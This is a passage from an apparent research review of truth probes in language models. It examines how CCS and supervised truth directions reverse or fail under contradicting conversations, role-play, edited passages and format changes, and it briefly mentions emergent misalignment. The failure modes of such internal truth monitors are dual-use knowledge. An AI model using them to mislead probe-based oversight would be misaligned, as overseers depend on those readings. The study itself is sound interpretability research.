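Lampinen and colleagues repeated the test with CCS at the model's middle layer, using the 70 runs that passed their accuracy check on generic questions. Without a conversation, these runs usually did better than chance on all the question sets. After the conversations, they often scored at or below chance on questions about consciousness and chakras, much like the supervised direction. This is the closest published test of an unsupervised truth direction on content that contradicts what a model would otherwise say.

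However, many of the runs also fell below chance on generic questions after a conversation. Neither conversation gives wrong answers to these questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and the model itself still answered them well. The direction in these runs can't have been following the conversation's answers, so it had apparently stopped working in the new context.

Below-chance accuracy on conflicting items could therefore have two causes. The direction might have followed the passage, or its sign might have reversed for everything in that context. A researcher can tell these apart by asking an unrelated question after the edited passage. If the direction still ranks the right answer higher, it more likely ranked Taiwan higher on the original question because of what the passage says.

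The fitting data may also have contributed. Lampinen and colleagues fit CCS on the same training questions as their main directions. If these included the opposite-day prompts, truth and the expected answer conflicted on a large share of the items, and in that case different CCS runs can find different features. Their accuracy check would not have distinguished such runs, because it used generic questions on which truth and the expected answer agree.

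A reversal along a fixed direction also doesn't mean that the model has lost the fact. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) makes this point about probes fitted on cases where the true answer is also the one the model is supposed to give. Such a probe can fail when another linear probe could still recover the truth, and testing it on more data of the same kind doesn't reveal the problem. After the chakra conversation, a newly fitted direction might have separated true from false answers correctly.

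#### Whether the model is playing a role

Lampinen and colleagues think role-play best explains the reversals, meaning that the activations adapt to the part the model is playing at that moment. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the readings moved back and forth with the speaker. In the chakra conversation, adding a turn where the model criticised its earlier replies moved the readings part of the way back. Results for the consciousness conversation were similar whether Gemma had written its own side or the researchers had replayed someone else's.

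Stories changed the readings much less than the conversations did. When the model's previous turn was a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, the readings on related questions hardly changed. They changed somewhat more after a story about a language model that becomes conscious and shares the tested model's name.

Of the smaller versions of Gemma 3, the 12-billion-parameter model showed similar but weaker reversals, and the 4-billion-parameter model showed little reliable change, possibly because it processes long contexts less well. Still, the pattern resembles the one for Alice's stated opinion, which the directions followed more completely in Chinchilla than in Mistral-7B, a much smaller model on which Laurito and colleagues later repeated the experiment.

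An edited passage has something in common with both kinds of context:

| Context | Where the false claims appear | How the prompt presents them | Effect on related questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed conversation | The model's own earlier turns | As sincere statements | Reversal |
| Science-fiction story | The model's own earlier turn | As fiction | Small |
| Edited passage | A text supplied to the model | As fact | Untested |

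An edited passage should act more like the conversations if the prompt only has to present a claim as fact, and should have less effect if the model has to have made the claim itself. The behavioural studies suggest that both matter, since models nearly always followed a contradicting sentence, but some did so less often after committing to their own answer. Role-play can't fully explain what unsupervised directions follow, because Farquhar and colleagues found that these directions could follow Alice's opinion when the model was not playing Alice.

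### Playing a character without adopting its beliefs

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested role-play more directly. They had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B play 15 historical characters, such as Charles Darwin, and scored statements with supervised truth probes. For each character, they compared false statements the person would have believed with false statements on the same topics that the person would have rejected. One false statement Darwin would have believed is that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether.

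A system prompt made Llama identify as the character every time. But for all 15 characters, the probe scores were only slightly higher for claims the character believed than for claims the character rejected. The difference was too small to place the believed claims among the true statements. Giving the model up to 32 biographical questions and answers, without naming the character, had a similar but weaker effect.

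Training changed the scores more than prompting did. On a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1, ordinary fine-tuning on a character's answers raised the scores of falsehoods the character believes by only 0.05 in Llama. A more intensive method, which also trains the model on self-descriptions written in character, raised them by 0.12. The largest shift was 0.28, for false claims about historical atrocities, and came from "emergent misalignment", in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model misbehave broadly.

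These results make it harder to explain the reversals in Gemma by role-play alone, since Llama adopted a role completely while its truth readings barely changed. The difference more likely comes from what the contexts contained than from where the statement appeared. Sturgeon and colleagues scored statements in the user's turn and Lampinen and colleagues scored answers in the model's turn, but Sturgeon's results did not change significantly when the statements were scored in the model's turn. The system prompts mainly described the character, while the chakra conversation argued for the claims that the questions were about. An edited passage also argues for the claim in question, so it is more like the conversation than the system prompts.

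Sturgeon and colleagues also fitted a direction that separates what a character would believe from what the character would reject. It was nearly orthogonal to the truth direction (cosine similarity −0.003). In the two-feature model, if passage support were also nearly orthogonal to truth, a passage would have almost no effect on scores along a truth direction fitted without passages. But the premises in EntailmentBank did change scores along such directions, so passage support may overlap with truth more than character belief does.

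They also took a probe fitted on plain text and tested it on statements in Llama's chat format. It ranked true statements above false ones with an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 56, but did no better than chance at layers 24 to 30. A change of format can therefore stop a direction from separating true statements from false ones, even when nothing in the prompt contradicts what the model knows.

### How far written evidence turns the direction

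Adarsh and colleagues used contexts that look more like passages. Their data include ConflictQA, which pairs each question with one text that supports a model's stored answer and another that contradicts it. A language model wrote these texts from scratch instead of editing existing passages, so each is a coherent argument for an answer. The supporting and contradicting sets each have 1,244 items.

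For every statement, the researchers told the model which response to give and recorded the activation just before it answered. They then measured the angle between the true-minus-false vectors *v* with and without the context:

cos *θ* = (*v*(with) · *v*(without)) / (|*v*(with)| |*v*(without)|).

Any text in the prompt turns the vector to some extent, so the experiment compared relevant contexts with five kinds of random context, such as strings of letters and unrelated Wikipedia paragraphs. The table gives the range of differences in the final layer. A positive number means the relevant context turned the vector further than the random one.

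| Model | Contradicting evidence | Supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +13.0° to +22.4° | −10.3° to +2.5° |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | +12.5° to +16.7° | +0.1° to +4.9° |
| Qwen3 4B | −0.8° to +8.5° | −9.1° to −1.5° |
| SmolLM3 3B | +2.0° to +4.9° | −3.1° to +1.7° |

In the two larger models, contradicting evidence turned the vector considerably more than random text did, while supporting evidence turned it about as much as random text or less. The models evidently process the contradiction, but the angle can't show which side they represent as true, because swapping the labels "true" and "false" for a statement reverses both vectors and leaves the angle between them unchanged.

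The vectors also contain more than truth. For each statement, one of the two responses begins with "Yes" and the other with "No", with or without the context. This Yes/No difference is part of both vectors and makes the angle between them smaller, regardless of how the model treats the evidence. A direction fitted across many statements, with the answer words balanced, would average the difference out, but the angles come from individual statements.

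The length of the vector has the same limitation, because it measures how far apart the true and false responses are but not their order. In Llama's final layer, the squared distance between true and false responses grew by an average of 20% with contradicting evidence and 34% with supporting evidence. The angles were only weakly related to the probabilities that the models gave to "True" and "False".

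It is also uncertain how many of these texts contradicted something the tested model knew. They contradict the stored answers of GPT-4, a much larger model, and Adarsh and colleagues acknowledge that their models may not know the facts. They kept only statements for which a model gave the requested response to all four prompts. With contradicting evidence in the prompt, Llama followed the instruction just 51% of the time, so its results come from a selected subset of the data.

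Adarsh and colleagues computed mass-mean directions from the prompts with contradicting evidence. Adding or subtracting these directions switched the output on every test prompt for three models and on 11% for Qwen. However, they labelled the responses by the facts, so if nearly all the contexts oppose the facts, those labels largely determine which side the direction marks as true. The experiment confirms that the directions affect the output in most of these models, but it doesn't show how a direction fitted on other data would classify responses when the evidence contradicts the facts.

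### Transfer to passages that no one has edited

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao and colleagues found that supervised probes fitted on bare statements generally separated right from wrong responses better than chance on tasks that supply a text. They fitted mass-mean and other probes on statements about topics such as cities and chemical elements, then applied them to Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 science questions from SciQ, yes/no questions from BoolQ and news summaries from XSum.

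The science and yes/no questions kept their original passages, so the right answer was usually both true and supported by the passage. Success on these questions therefore doesn't show whether a direction tracks the stored fact or the passage. Bao and colleagues note that following a false context is acceptable if the aim is to stay faithful to the text, but not if it is to be factually correct.

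The news summaries come closer to separating the two. A model is unlikely to have stored every detail of a particular article, so telling an accurate summary from an inaccurate one should require the text. If a direction fitted on bare statements can do this, truth and support from a text probably share part of a direction. But the accurate summaries came from the original dataset and the inaccurate ones from a separate collection of annotated summaries, so a probe could have picked up differences in style.

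Bao and colleagues also tested the probes on MMLU, a set of exam questions, with five worked examples before each question. Making three of the five examples wrong had almost no effect on the probes. This is mild evidence that nearby false text about something else doesn't disturb a supervised truth direction. The result resembles the stability of the generic questions in Gemma, but it doesn't show what happens when the false text answers the question being asked.

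### Substituted passages with a different kind of probe

Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) used entity-substituted passages in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*. Their main results are for Llama 3 8B on NQ-Swap, a set of 4,746 question pairs that Longpre and colleagues made from Natural Questions. Each item has a question, a passage supporting the stored answer, an edited passage and the answer that each passage supports. They gave the model a question with one of the passages and read its activations at the end of the prompt, before it answered.

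They then fitted two supervised logistic regression probes. The first identified whether the prompt contained the original passage or the edited one. It was no better than chance in the early layers and peaked at about 90% accuracy around layer 14. The second used only prompts with edited passages to predict whether the model would output the stored answer or the passage's, and it improved until layer 16. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model first detects a conflict and then selects a source.

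Neither probe gives a score to Germany or Taiwan. A conflict probe would give the same output on a prompt whether the model represented the passage or the stored fact as true. It could also succeed by detecting oddities in an edited text, such as a date that fits Germany but not Taiwan. The second probe, like other probes for the source of an answer, predicts what the model will write, not which answer the model represents as true.

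The order of the layers is still useful for designing a test. Bao and colleagues found that true and false statements were most clearly separated at layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of Zhao's model. If the same holds for edited passages, a truth direction read at that layer could reflect a stage before the model has selected between the passage and its stored fact, and might not match the output. The comparison is loose because contrast pairs already include an answer when their activations are read, while Zhao and colleagues read activations before the answer.

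Laraspata, Castellano and Vessio (2025) repeated the conflict probe in *Analyzing the Correlation Between Hallucinations and Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* and reached about 80% accuracy at layer 13. To test whether a knowledge conflict looks the same inside a model as a hallucination (a false or unverifiable answer), they applied the conflict probes to three collections of answers that include hallucinated ones. They also trained small neural networks to detect Falcon-7B's hallucinations on trivia questions, then applied these networks to the model's activations on NQ-Swap.

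That last experiment is similar to the missing test because it applies a detector of false answers, fitted on data without conflicts, to substituted passages. But the detector is supervised and nonlinear, and Laraspata and colleagues scored it on whether it flagged the prompts with edited passages. They conclude that the internal patterns of hallucination can't be reduced to those of knowledge conflict. A detector could flag an edited passage because the model is about to give a false answer or because the prompt is unusual, but either way, it wouldn't rank the two candidate answers. NQ-Swap already includes both answers for every question, so building contrast pairs from it would require no new passages.
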